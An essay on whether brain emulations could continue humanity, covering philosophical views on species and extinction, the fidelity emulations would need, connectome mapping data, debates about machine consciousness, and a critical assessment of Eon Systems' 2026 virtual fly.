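Shared psychology and culture could supply this. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2023) describes a future with no human organisms but with billions of emulated minds that ultimately derive from scans of *Homo sapiens* and still have psychologies and virtual bodies much like ours. He asks whether these people aren't human in some meaningful sense. Case 1 easily passes a test of shared psychology and culture, and case 3 probably does. Case 5 could pass too, if the engineers produced minds with ordinary human feelings and taught them our languages and history.

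But likeness without descent isn't enough. If creatures just like us evolved in another galaxy after an asteroid had killed everyone here, humanity would not have come back. Likeness may also be too strict a requirement for our remote descendants, whose values could differ greatly from ours because they had corrected our mistakes. Mogensen suggests that someone who cares mainly about good values should consider whether the changes that lead from us to them could be ratified. On that approach, successors may become very alien, provided they do so for the right reasons.

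The last candidate is recognition, the idea that a successor belongs to the lineage if the people before it accept it as theirs. Some people would already accept emulations. Ulrich, in *An Ecosystem for Emulated Minds*, an article for the Carboncopies Foundation, calls them the "uploaded kin" of biological humans. In case 1, most people presumably chose the scan because they expected to wake up afterwards. They thought of the emulations as themselves, not as their heirs, and on the pessimist's view they were mistaken. In case 3, the answer depends on how the last biological humans felt about the emulations. In case 5, the engineers might be proud of their creations while everyone else found them repellent. Recognition also seems unable to settle descent, because a father who disowns his son still has a son, and leaving property to someone does not make them a descendant.

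A test that requires both causal descent and shared psychology does better than any of these tests alone. It excludes the diary, which has no psychology to share, and the creatures in the other galaxy, which aren't causally descended from humans. Case 1 passes the combined test. Case 3 passes as long as the emulations stay reasonably like the people they came from. Case 5 remains doubtful, because it isn't clear whether minds built from pooled brain data descend from the original minds or only from information about them.

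### Child, clone or portrait

An emulation is like a child in that it comes from a human being and may outlive that person. If the pessimists are right, it is also a new person. But a child starts with no memories and has a childhood of its own, whereas the emulation of a seventy-year-old widow starts with seventy years of memories and grief for a husband it never met. Children also don't believe that they are their parents, and having a child doesn't normally require the parent's death.

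Emulations and clones are both copies of a person, but an emulation has her memories without her genes, while a clone has only her genes. A human clone would therefore be much like an identical twin born years later. It would plainly be a member of *Homo sapiens*, but it would have no better claim than a twin to carry on the original's plans or friendships.

An emulation, like a portrait, is a likeness of a person in a different material, and its features depend on that person's. But a portrait can't do anything, while an emulation could read the news, change its mind about the person's politics and fall out with the person's brother. The comparison therefore fails, though it appeals to people who think uploading leaves only a memorial. It becomes much better if emulations aren't conscious, because Case 1 would then leave eight billion moving likenesses and no conscious people to look at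 them.

### Species as historical populations

The biological view has a better argument against emulations than their lack of genes, based on what kind of thing a species is.

The philosopher David Hull argues in *A Matter of Individuality* that species must be historical entities, each confined to a particular region of space and time, if they are to play their part in evolution. The biologist Michael Ghiselin (1974), in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem*, sets out what follows if species are individuals in this sense. The name of a species is a proper name, and a species has no defining properties and no instances. Organisms are parts of their species rather than members of it, somewhat as your hand is part of you. Gold, by contrast, is a class with a defining property, since anything made of atoms with 79 protons is gold, wherever in the universe it is. If *Homo sapiens* were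 a class like gold, we could list the properties that make something human and check how many of them an emulation has.

If this is right, no degree of likeness could make an emulation part of the species. The creatures in the other galaxy would not be *Homo sapiens* even if they matched us gene for gene, because they would not be part of this population's history. An emulation is connected to that history, since members of the species made it, but being made by a species doesn't make something part of it, just as a dam built by beavers isn't part of the beaver species.

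This view excludes emulations because they aren't parts of the reproducing population. That makes it awkward for someone who wants to exclude them because they have no cells. If species have no defining properties, having cells can't be one. Ghiselin defines species as the most extensive units within which reproductive competition occurs, and compares them to firms in an economy. The emulations in case 3 might compete with one another to be copied, so on a loose reading of this definition they would form a new unit that had split off from *Homo sapiens*, much as former employees leave a firm to found another. Since one species can descend from another, the human lineage could then continue after *Homo sapiens* had ended. A strict biologist would reply that species arise when populations of organisms divide, which hasn't happened here.

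One can accept everything Hull and Ghiselin say about species and still deny that it matters, because "humanity" in a moral argument need not be a biological term. Finneron-Burns gives several examples in which the species still exists but humanity seems to be over. One is the virus that destroys reason. Another is a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can keep themselves alive but can't rebuild the population. Mogensen observes that his world of emulations will strike many of us as very different in value from ordinary extinction, which suggests that the survival of a biological group may be the wrong thing to ask about. Some writers on existential risk define "humanity" broadly for similar reasons.

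The counter-reply is that this changes the subject. If a park planned to keep excellent robotic tigers after the last real one died, someone worried about tigers would not be reassured to hear that "tiger" need not be a biological term.

Finneron-Burns takes this side despite her examples. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so humanity ends if uploads replace us, even if they can do everything we can. This is consistent with her examples, which show only that having living members of the species isn't enough for humanity to survive, not that it is unnecessary. She accepts that she must explain why bodies matter, and she draws on a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. From a cosmic point of view, it makes no difference which beings reason and make art, but it may matter to us that humans do, because we feel kinship with our own kind.

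Kinship is a weak reason for insisting on bodies. Ulrich evidently feels it towards emulations, and others might too once their own relatives had been scanned. Finneron-Burns treats uploads the same way as aliens and advanced AI, but most people would probably feel differently about an emulation of their own mother than about an alien. The tiger example is also weak, because much of what people love in one another isn't physical, unlike much of what they admire in tigers.

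If someone says that *Homo sapiens* survives in case 3, it is fair to accuse them of changing the subject. The accusation is weaker when the question is what we should want to happen, because the answer depends on whether our reasons for wanting humanity to survive also apply to emulations.

### Which reasons carry over

*What's wrong with human extinction?* (Finneron-Burns, 2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and involve psychological traumas. In case 1, conscious emulations would largely meet the concerns about future lives and civilization, since they could keep creating new people and doing science. The concern about death remains if scanning kills people. There might be little trauma, because people who expected to wake up would enter the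 scanner calmly.

Finneron-Burns argues that under contractualism, only harms to existing people count. Contractualists hold, roughly, that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and people who never exist can't reject anything. If she is right, whether case 1 involves a wrong depends on what the scan does to the people who enter it and whether they have grounds to complain. Whether emulations continue the lineage has little bearing on it.

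Scheffler's argument is about people who will not live to see the future. He asks us to imagine living a normal life span while knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our own death. He thinks many activities would then seem less worth doing. Cancer research, for example, may take a long time to succeed, and its value lies mostly in helping many people over many years. Researchers happily do this work even though they expect to die before it is finished, but they might well stop if everyone else were about to die too. Scheffler concludes that, in certain respects, the existence of future people we will never know matters more to us than our own survival. He admits that he is guessing about how people would react, and the novel he draws on is weak evidence, but his point about cancer research is convincing.

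Emulations would be only partial substitutes for future people. In case 1, the cancer researcher's work would lose its point because nobody would have a body that could get cancer. Designing earthquake-proof buildings would still be useful, because the computers would need to be housed. A novelist would still have readers only if emulations are conscious. Scheffler also thinks that people join traditions partly to preserve what they value beyond their own lives. Emulations could easily continue a tradition of philosophical argument, but winemaking might survive only as a simulation.

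Our personal ties to the future may carry over best of all. Scheffler compares a future that still contains people we care about to "a party one had to leave early", and a future without them to a room full of strangers. He adds that the people who outlive us need not be our biological descendants. The emulations in case 1 would remember their originals' friends and probably still love them, which we can't expect of our great-great-grandchildren. In case 3, this would comfort mainly the few hundred people who were scanned and those who knew them.

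Toby Handfield, in a paper on how our species should end, argues that the main reasons for prolonging it will be partial ones, which arise from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. If so, recognition matters again, even though it can't turn an emulation into a descendant. If the last biological humans cared about the emulations and had projects that only emulations could finish, they would have partial reasons to want the emulations to carry on.

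Frick contrasts two answers to the question of why humanity should survive. The first is that we have reason to maximize the number of happy lives. Happy emulations would serve this purpose as well as happy organisms, and perhaps better, since they might need fewer resources. The second is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is the right response to that value. He finds humanity special for its capacities, including complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history. A good emulation could have all of these.

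It doesn't follow that emulations would preserve what Frick values. The capacities he lists may make humanity valuable, but the value may belong to humanity itself. Finneron-Burns mentions the Great Sphinx of Giza, which we can cherish without wanting more Sphinxes. If somebody demolished it, a perfect copy made from a laser scan would have the same shape, but the original we cherished would be gone. Humanity, she says, is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones. Since humanity survives by replacement, a defender of the biological view can't object to replacement itself. He has to argue that emulations are the wrong kind of replacement, and the capacities on Frick's list give him no reason to think so. He could appeal to the conservative idea that we should preserve valuable things that already exist, which Mogensen thinks would naturally lead us to define humanity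 by both mental and physical similarity to people now. Even then, an emulation with a human mind and a virtual human body would be a borderline case.

Frick also thinks we have reason to want humanity to survive in a flourishing state, not just that it "grimly soldiers on". His argument therefore gives us little reason to want a future in which the emulations in case 3 spend all their time working and take no pleasure in it, even if they are human.

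## How faithful must a brain emulation be to count as a human mind?

Real emulations would contain mistakes, unlike the perfect ones discussed so far. An emulation might talk nonsense, talk sensibly but remember nothing of the scanned person's life, or remember all of it but feel nothing. Fidelity is how closely an emulation matches the original brain in structure, activity and behaviour. How much is needed depends on what the emulation is supposed to be.

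### From a parts list to a person

Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible levels of success in brain emulation. The lowest two are a parts list, which is an inventory of the brain's components and how they interact, and a complete scan. Together these make a brain database, which links every object in the scan to something in the model. The database isn't an emulation because nothing is running yet. The first running model, a "functional" emulation, only has to produce basic activity of the right kind, such as the slow waves of deep sleep.

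The higher levels of success in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap are species generic and individual emulations, followed by three that the roadmap largely sets aside, which concern social roles, experience and personal identity. An emulation could fill a social role by doing somebody's job. In the limiting case, people who knew the original couldn't tell which of the two was answering them. If an emulation continued the original person, it would be rational for someone about to be scanned to care about its future as she cares about her own. Sandberg and Bostrom admit that it isn't obvious how far the last three levels follow from the earlier ones.

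*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* lists eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be modeled. Level 1 represents the mind as a set of high-level modules, as early AI programs did. Level 4 is a network of neurons that fire in pulses, with a changing strength for each synapse. Level 5 adds the voltages and ion channels of the cell membrane, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. The remaining levels go down through proteins and single molecules to quantum effects. Coarser models need less computing power to run but more understanding to build. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop that led to the roadmap, most participants thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought an emulation might need parts of levels 8 and 9, at least at first.

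All of this assumes "scale separation", meaning that above some size the brain's workings don't depend on the fine details below it. Computers have this property, so a programmer can emulate an old machine's logic without modelling its electric currents. Turbulent water lacks it, because small eddies alter large ones. The brain could be like either. It works despite a lot of noise, which suggests many details don't matter, but stimulating a single neuron can change an animal's decision about what it senses. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no suitable cut-off.

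### Some human or this human

A species-generic emulation can use typical values where scan data are missing. If the scan doesn't show how strong a synapse is, engineers can enter the average for synapses of that type, and the result may still be a working human brain, able to learn a language. An individual emulation of a particular woman must already speak her languages and remember the name of her first teacher, which engineers can't recover by averaging data from other people.

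Requiring an individual emulation to be more like your brain than like anyone else's is also a looser test than it sounds, because the emulation could pass and still have no memory of ten years of your life. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore also require it to keep most of your memories and skills. A destructive scan leaves no working original for comparison, so testers would have to rely on records and the judgment of friends, who might be too easily satisfied.

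Each time engineers fill a gap in an imperfect scan with what is typical of humans, the emulation becomes a little more like an average human. With enough replacements, it could be a healthy, likeable human mind that doesn't match anyone who ever lived. This failure might be harder to notice than a broken mind.

### What researchers have mapped and recorded

An individual emulation would need a connectome, a complete map of a brain's neurons and the synapses between them. It would probably also need recordings of the neurons' activity. The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 report with fly maps finished since then.

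| | Neurons (approx.) | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All of it, in several individuals | About half the neurons |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | All of it, in one male and one female | Nearly the whole brain, but usually too coarsely to separate single neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | Up to a million neurons near the surface |
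| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples, in hospital patients |

Even the small human sample is mostly unchecked. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, and proofreaders have fully corrected only 104 neurons.

The map of the male fly brain, published in September 2026, took about four years and contains more than 300 million connections. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* points out that with only two complete maps, nobody knows how much fly brains naturally vary. Engineers emulating an individual need to know this kind of variation to tell personal differences from errors in the map. The method also involves some guesswork, because cutting the tissue leaves small gaps between blocks. International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* explains that the team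 used generative AI to make the tissue look continuous. This mainly makes neurons easier to trace in a fly, but anything the software invented at the seams of a human brain would become part of the emulated person's brain.

The next large target is the mouse. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that checking the traced neurons by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. The work could take 17 years. Asimov Press now considers about $100 million and five years realistic, because researchers can swell the tissue until light microscopes can resolve its connections, label neurons with distinct colours, and leave much of the checking to software. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, expect a cost closer to $30 million in the near future.

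These lower figures are forecasts from people who favour such projects. Mapping a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex took over 150 scientists more than seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. Still, costs have fallen. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron cost about $16,500 to reconstruct in the first worm map and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

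A human brain has roughly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse brain. At $100 million per mouse brain and the same price per cubic millimetre, one human scan would cost about $300 billion. Scanning 300 people, enough for cases 2 and 3, would cost $90 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. Case 1 needs eight billion scans, so prices would have to fall to a tiny fraction of even the optimistic estimates.

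### Why a wiring map is not enough

Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C. Each sends C a signal of strength 1 when it fires, and C fires if the total reaches its threshold. If the threshold is 1, C fires when either A or B does. If it is 2, C fires only when both do. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it when C will fire. Real neurons have many more such unknowns, including whether each synapse excites or inhibits, how strong it is, and how quickly it changes with use.

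Researchers have a complete map of the worm's nervous system, one of the simplest, but they can't tell from the map alone how it works. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a study in which Randi and others used light to activate individual neurons in the worm and measured the effects on other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the routes expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act on distant cells without a synapse.

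The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published a similar criticism of the 2008 roadmap. The roadmap concentrates on collecting structural data and doesn't explicitly address "system identification", which means working out what an unknown component does from how it responds. Until someone does this, it is hard to know how much detail a scan needs.

Wiring does reveal a lot, though. In 2024 a group at UC Berkeley built a model from the fly connectome and sent simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons. The resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But feeding is an instinct that flies share, so this is evidence that the model captures what flies have in common. A model of one particular fly would also have to reproduce that fly's habits, such as whether it prefers to turn left or right. Even genetically identical flies differ in this preference,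 and each keeps its own for days.

Recording a brain's activity before scanning it would help, but recording is harder to scale up than mapping. Technicians can take years to image dead tissue, whereas they must record activity in a living animal without harming it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-neuron recordings of whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They therefore suggest learning how structure determines function in worms, flies and fish, where researchers can measure nearly everything, and then applying the lessons to larger brains. This is sensible, but a rule that works in a worm may not hold in humans. For example, most worm neurons are not thought to fire in the sharp pulses that human brains rely on.

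### Can memory be read from a preserved brain?

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, of whom 33 had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 came from the abstract lists of a computational neuroscience conference. It asked them about a laboratory animal whose brain had been chemically fixed and then cooled for storage, with ideal results.

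The median respondent gave a 41% chance that such a brain would keep enough information for someone to decode at least some long-term memories. Answers peaked at about 10% and again at about 75%, so the median falls between two groups. The median estimate that an emulation would accurately reproduce the animal's long-term memory behaviour was 40% if the engineers had the animal's brain structure and recordings from other members of its species, and 62% if they also had recordings from the animal itself. Many respondents therefore seem to believe that recordings from other members of the species can't fully replace recordings from the individual.

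Although 70.5% of respondents agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of patterns of connection and synaptic strength, they did not agree on what a scan has to capture. A majority thought a scan would need to record the types and locations of individual biomolecules in at least some instances, and electron microscopes record very little of that. The median respondent expected the first human emulation around 2125.

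The survey measures opinion, and its sample is not very representative. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the conference group responded, and one author works for a foundation devoted to preserving people for possible revival.

There is direct evidence that some stable structure holds long-term memories. In certain operations, surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and *Structural brain preservation* notes that memory and personality survive without much harm. Short-term memories are more likely to depend on ongoing activity, so an emulated person might forget the walk to the clinic. The surgical patients' recovery shows that the information is somewhere in the brain, but because they keep all of their own tissue, it doesn't show that a microscope can see that information.

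### A hundred billion errors

Suppose that a human brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and that a scan gets 99.9% of them right. The number of errors is

10¹⁴ × (1 − 0.999) = 10¹¹,

or a hundred billion. That sounds disastrous. But spread evenly over 86 billion neurons, it is little more than one faulty synapse per neuron, out of about 1,200.

Healthy brains also change all the time, yet a person doesn't become someone else in a month. Microscopists who watch the same living mice for weeks see some dendritic spines, the tiny bumps that carry many of the brain's synapses, disappear while others form. In parts of the adult cortex, a few per cent of spines turn over each month, while in part of the hippocampus most do within several weeks. Nobody has measured this properly in living people, but if 1% of human synapses turned over in a month, that would be 10¹² changes, ten times as many as the errors in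 the scan.

This comparison is reassuring only if the scan's errors resemble ordinary turnover. Large, strong synapses tend to last while small ones come and go, and the brain adjusts as they change. If the scanner mostly missed small synapses, the damage might be like a few days of ordinary life. But the same number of errors could include most of the connections of the few tens of thousands of brainstem cells that supply much of the brain's noradrenaline, and the emulation might be unable to stay alert.

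Some serious errors wouldn't appear in the total. If the scan finds every synapse correctly but the software makes all the inhibitory ones slightly too weak, the map is 100% accurate, yet the emulation might have seizures, as people can when a drug blocks inhibition. The total can also include errors that matter little. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues describe spines on hippocampal neurons that vanish in the cold and reappear in the same places on rewarming, so a map of a cold brain might lack many synapses that the living brain could have restored.

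We can't tell whether 99.9% fidelity is enough until we know which errors change behaviour or character. Researchers could test this by adding different kinds of errors to a good emulation of a trained animal to see when it loses its training or its individual habits. Nobody has an emulation good enough for this yet. Memory tests alone wouldn't be enough for people, since damage to the frontal lobes can change someone's character while leaving most memories intact.

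Errors that hardly matter for one person could also matter for a civilization. In case 1, the same software might process everyone's scan. Random errors would differ from person to person, but a software error would alter all eight billion people in the same way. If it made each of them a little less anxious, most families might not notice, yet the whole population's temperament would have changed without anyone intending it.

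### Would it feel anything?

An emulation with no experiences would not have a human mind in the sense most people care about, however well it behaved. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence that the same mental states can exist in different materials. This inference seems hasty, because an accurate emulation would copy the mechanisms that made the original person talk about feelings, and so would talk about them whether or not it felt anything.

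Chalmers has a better argument, known as "fading qualia". Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. The argument uses the neuron-by-neuron replacement described earlier, but to defend the survival of consciousness rather than of the person:

1. Suppose that a silicon brain whose parts do exactly the same jobs as a person's neurons would have no experiences.
2. Surgeons could turn the person's brain into that silicon brain by replacing one neuron at a time. Experience would be present at the start and absent at the end.
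3. So it must either vanish at a single replacement or fade gradually.
4. If it vanished at a single replacement, one neuron would make the difference between a full conscious life and nothing.
5. If it faded, there would be a stage at which the patient had only washed-out experiences. Because the new parts do the same jobs, he would still insist that he saw bright red. He would be alert and reasoning normally, yet wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing.
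6. Both possibilities are implausible, so the silicon brain is probably conscious.

People can be wrong about their own experience. Some patients who go blind through brain damage deny that they are blind. Chalmers can reply that the damage has disturbed their thinking, whereas nothing has gone wrong with the thinking of the patient in his argument. This makes fading seem implausible, but it doesn't prove that fading is impossible, and Chalmers doesn't claim that it does.

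The argument only covers parts that do everything relevant that a neuron does, so a crude emulation that ignored half of the brain's chemistry wouldn't qualify. Extending the argument from chips in a skull to a program in a data centre requires a further step. Chalmers thinks the program is enough if the computer's physical states affect one another in the same pattern as the brain's, but some of his opponents deny this.

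One biological objection comes from the philosopher John Searle, who points out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. A simulated brain might likewise produce no consciousness. But a simulated calculator really does add numbers, so an emulation would be conscious if consciousness is like addition rather than wetness. Searle's comparison doesn't settle which it is, though the fading argument gives some reason to think it is more like addition.

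A second biological objection, associated with the neuroscientist Anil Seth, ties consciousness to life. Brains belong to bodies that constantly work to keep themselves alive, and feelings such as hunger and fear may come from regulating that process. A computer has no metabolism to protect. The reply is that if metabolism affects how neurons signal, a good emulation has to include the effect. If it doesn't, consciousness could disappear without changing what the patient thinks or says, as with the man who insists that he sees bright red. Anyone who believes that life itself is essential has to accept that such a man is possible, which counts against the view but doesn't make it contradictory.

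According to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, even a perfect brain emulation would have almost no consciousness on an ordinary computer. The theory holds that consciousness depends on how far a physical system's parts constrain one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately, which is measured by a quantity called Φ (phi). Φ depends on the machine's physical wiring rather than its program, and an ordinary computer has much the same circuits whether it is emulating a brain or running a spreadsheet.

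Critics reply that the theory gives absurd results in other cases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a simple grid of logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Some people think this refutes the theory, while others think he is being consistent. Engineers could also build chips whose physical connections resemble those of neurons, and emulations running on them could be conscious according to the theory. The objection therefore applies only to uploads run on the wrong hardware. If the theory is true, moving the population of case 1 to a cheaper data centre could end their conscious experience, even though they would still say that the move had gone well.

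Making an emulation more faithful can't settle this dispute, because adding detail to a program doesn't change its material or its hardware. The fading argument seems to me stronger than the objections to it, but it doesn't justify the confidence we would want before scanning eight billion people.

### Bodies and hormones

Sandberg and Bostrom assume that accurate behaviour requires simulating only the brain and some parts of the body. The body still matters, and Asimov Press includes hormones among the things any viable emulation has to model. For example, an underactive thyroid can make a person slow and depressed, and a rush of adrenaline changes how she reacts to a noise. An emulation with a perfect copy of her neurons but the wrong hormones might be recognizable yet constantly out of sorts.

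A brain emulation would need the signals that the liver and other organs send to the brain, at the right times and in response to the right events, but it wouldn't need a cell-by-cell emulation of the liver itself. A scan of a dead brain doesn't show how those signals rose and fell over an ordinary week, so the engineers would need measurements from the living person or would have to use typical values. Typical values would make the emulated person a little more average.

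An emulation with no body at all might lack a self or lose its sanity, as well as being less accurate. In *Consciousness and the Self*, a student essay that draws on Kant, Saqib argues that a scanned brain with no connection to an outside world would lack half of what a self requires, but that a simulated body and surroundings could supply it. Dreams suggest that consciousness can continue for a while with little input from outside. People with severe paralysis also remain themselves, although their brains still receive hormones and signals from their organs. Neither example shows what would happen to an emulation that had received nothing from a body since it was switched on, and it would be reckless to assume that it would stay sane.

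People who think bodily activity is part of the mind won't accept a simulated body as a substitute. They may be right that a virtual meal isn't a meal. But if the emulation is conscious, and it gets hungry, enjoys the food and feels full afterwards, its psychology is human in the respects that most of us would care about.

### Three thresholds

"Faithful enough" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

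| Threshold | What it takes | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It behaves like a human | The full range of human behaviour and learning | Years of observation in varied situations |
| It has a human mind | Human experiences as well as human behaviour | Behaviour, plus a good theory of consciousness |
| It is this person | Her memories, skills and character, and whatever personal identity requires | Records of her life and brain, plus a good theory of identity |

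An emulation of an average person, assembled from typical values, would meet the second threshold because it would have a human mind, but fail the third because it would not be anyone who was scanned. An emulation could also match a woman's memories and manner so well that her family accepted it, and still fail the second threshold because it felt nothing.

If the emulations in case 1 only behave like humans, nobody has survived and there may be no one in the computers to care about. If they have human minds, but errors in the emulation have erased most of what made each person distinct, the scanned people are gone on any psychological view of identity. Humanity could still survive those errors as a lineage, because the emulations were derived from human brains and share a human psychology.

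## When is a system built from brain data an emulation, and when is it a new kind of AI?

Each emulation discussed so far came from a scan of one person, but engineers already use brain data to build systems that copy nobody. People now use "upload" and "digital twin" for systems ranging from neuron-by-neuron models of a single brain to chatbots given an interview transcript. Where the successors in case 5 fall in this range affects whether they could count as human.

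### Origin, correspondence and transfer

Three questions separate an emulation from brain-derived AI fairly well:

1. Origin: does the system derive from one identifiable person?
2. Correspondence: do its parts correspond to parts of that person's brain?
3. Transfer: does it stay accurate in situations outside the data that engineers fitted it to?

An emulation has to derive from a particular person's brain, resemble that brain in structure, and predict what the person would do. A typical brain averaged from thousands of scans fails the first test because it doesn't derive from any one person. A table listing what a particular woman would do in every possible situation would derive from her and always be right, but nothing in it would correspond to her neurons. A model with her exact wiring but the wrong strength at every synapse would resemble her brain but predict nothing she does.

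Whether a system originates from a particular person is a matter of degree, because most systems mix one person's data with other people's. A rough test is to delete everything that came from that person and see what is left. Nothing would be left of a one-to-one emulation. A language model whose training data included the person's letters could still write letters, but not in that person's style. An emulation with gaps filled from population averages falls in between, but closer to the one-to-one emulation, because without the person's scan the engineers would have typical synapse strengths but no wiring to apply them to.

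Whether a model corresponds to a brain depends on how closely the two are compared. Zanichelli and colleagues set a demanding standard for what they call a "minimal brain emulation", which requires a complete and verified connectome, neurons modelled in several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting chemical signals, and nearly all the neurons in the body. They treat accuracy separately, so a model could meet this standard and still be inaccurate. None of the models they rated scored highly on every dimension. A looser standard seems enough for classification, namely that each neuron has an identifiable counterpart and the counterparts affect one another along the same routes.

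Transfer is the hardest to check because nobody can test every situation, but correspondence helps. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* compares a weather simulation, which goes wrong when run too far ahead, with an emulator for an old games console, which runs any game correctly because it reproduces the logic of the hardware. The essay calls this a guarantee, but it holds only if the emulation includes enough detail, and finding that out takes testing. Some of the best tests interfere with the system. If researchers simulate a drug that blocks one kind of receptor, an emulation should go wrong in the way the person would, whereas a model without receptors can't be tested this way.

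The table applies the criteria to five kinds of system.

| | Origin | Correspondence | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one model of one brain | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the detail is sufficient |
| The same, with gaps filled from averages | Mostly | Mostly | Better for what people share than for personal habits |
| Network trained to predict one brain's activity | Yes | Only where an output stands for a recorded neuron | Near the recorded conditions |
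| Network trained on many brains | No | Not to any one brain | Possibly to new people |
| Language model imitating a named person | Only a thin layer | No | Weak for what makes the person different |

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The Berkeley fly model mentioned earlier comes closest to the top row. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, gave each of 127,400 neurons in a fly's brain its own counterpart. All the model neurons follow one simple rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire:

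dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

Here v is the neuron's voltage, g is the input from other neurons, V₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and T sets how fast the voltage changes. Without input, the voltage leaks back to rest. If the voltage climbs to −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. By firing, it raises or lowers the voltage of every neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. Shiu and colleagues took the wiring from the connectome and nearly all the other numbers from earlier research. They adjusted only one number, the strength assigned to each synapse.

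In every simulation, activating the sugar-sensing neurons triggered a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. With the connection strengths shuffled at random, the motor neuron fired in 1 simulation out of 100, so the result depended on the real wiring.

Shiu and colleagues then tested 106 types of neuron in living flies, using light to switch on one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 would make the proboscis extend, and 10 did. Of the 95 that it predicted would not, 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but most types don't cause an extension, so always predicting none would have scored 87%. Finding 10 of the 14 types that do cause one is more impressive. Of all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% were right, or 84% excluding these 106.

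The model also predicted that one group of taste neurons suppresses feeding, and experiments on real flies confirmed it. This was surprising because researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to low levels of salt. Since nobody had trained the model on fly behaviour, its correct prediction is good evidence of transfer.

The fly brain model is less accurate where chemical signals travel outside the synapses. It also fails to capture neurons that work by releasing others from inhibition, because all its neurons are silent until something activates them, so none are inhibited to begin with. It does not simulate hunger or learning. The model was built from one fly's brain, but because that fly was dead, all the tests used other flies. The tests are therefore evidence of how well the model matches flies in general, rather than the fly that was scanned.

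### The fly that Eon Systems "uploaded"

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body. In the company's video, the virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. Shiu now works at Eon, so the figure is probably the 91% from the 2024 paper. If so, it is the share of checked predictions about taste and grooming circuits that held up, not the share of a fly's behavior that the model reproduces.

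The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds, the software reads the activity of a few output neurons, and the body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses next. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands down from the brain. Eon used a handful and manually set how strongly each affects the body.

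The brain model influenced when the fly groomed or fed, how fast it walked and which way it turned, but controllers that engineers had trained to imitate real flies coordinated its six legs. These controllers replaced the roughly 15,000 neurons of the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The flickering visual system in the video came from a separate model, and Eon Systems admits that the system was "somewhat decorative" because it had little effect on behaviour.

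Critics concluded that the video is almost no evidence of an upload. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation adds that a body already programmed to balance and walk smooths out errors in the brain's signals, so it could seem to behave like a fly even if those signals were random.

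Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington came close to demonstrating this. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that they connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and got it to walk using deep reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training, even though worms have no legs. The comparison with Eon's fly is inexact because Brunton's team trained an extra network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, whereas Eon says it set the link between brain and body by hand. (The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, which may refer to how its walking controller learned.) But the experiment shows that we can infer very little about the brain controlling a body from lifelike walking.

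The trigger for feeding probably does depend on the connectome, because shuffling the connections ruined the sugar response in the original model. Eon could measure how much the connectome contributes by running the virtual fly with shuffled connections and counting how often it still grooms, eats and finds the food, but its account includes no such test. Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly is not a full copy and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

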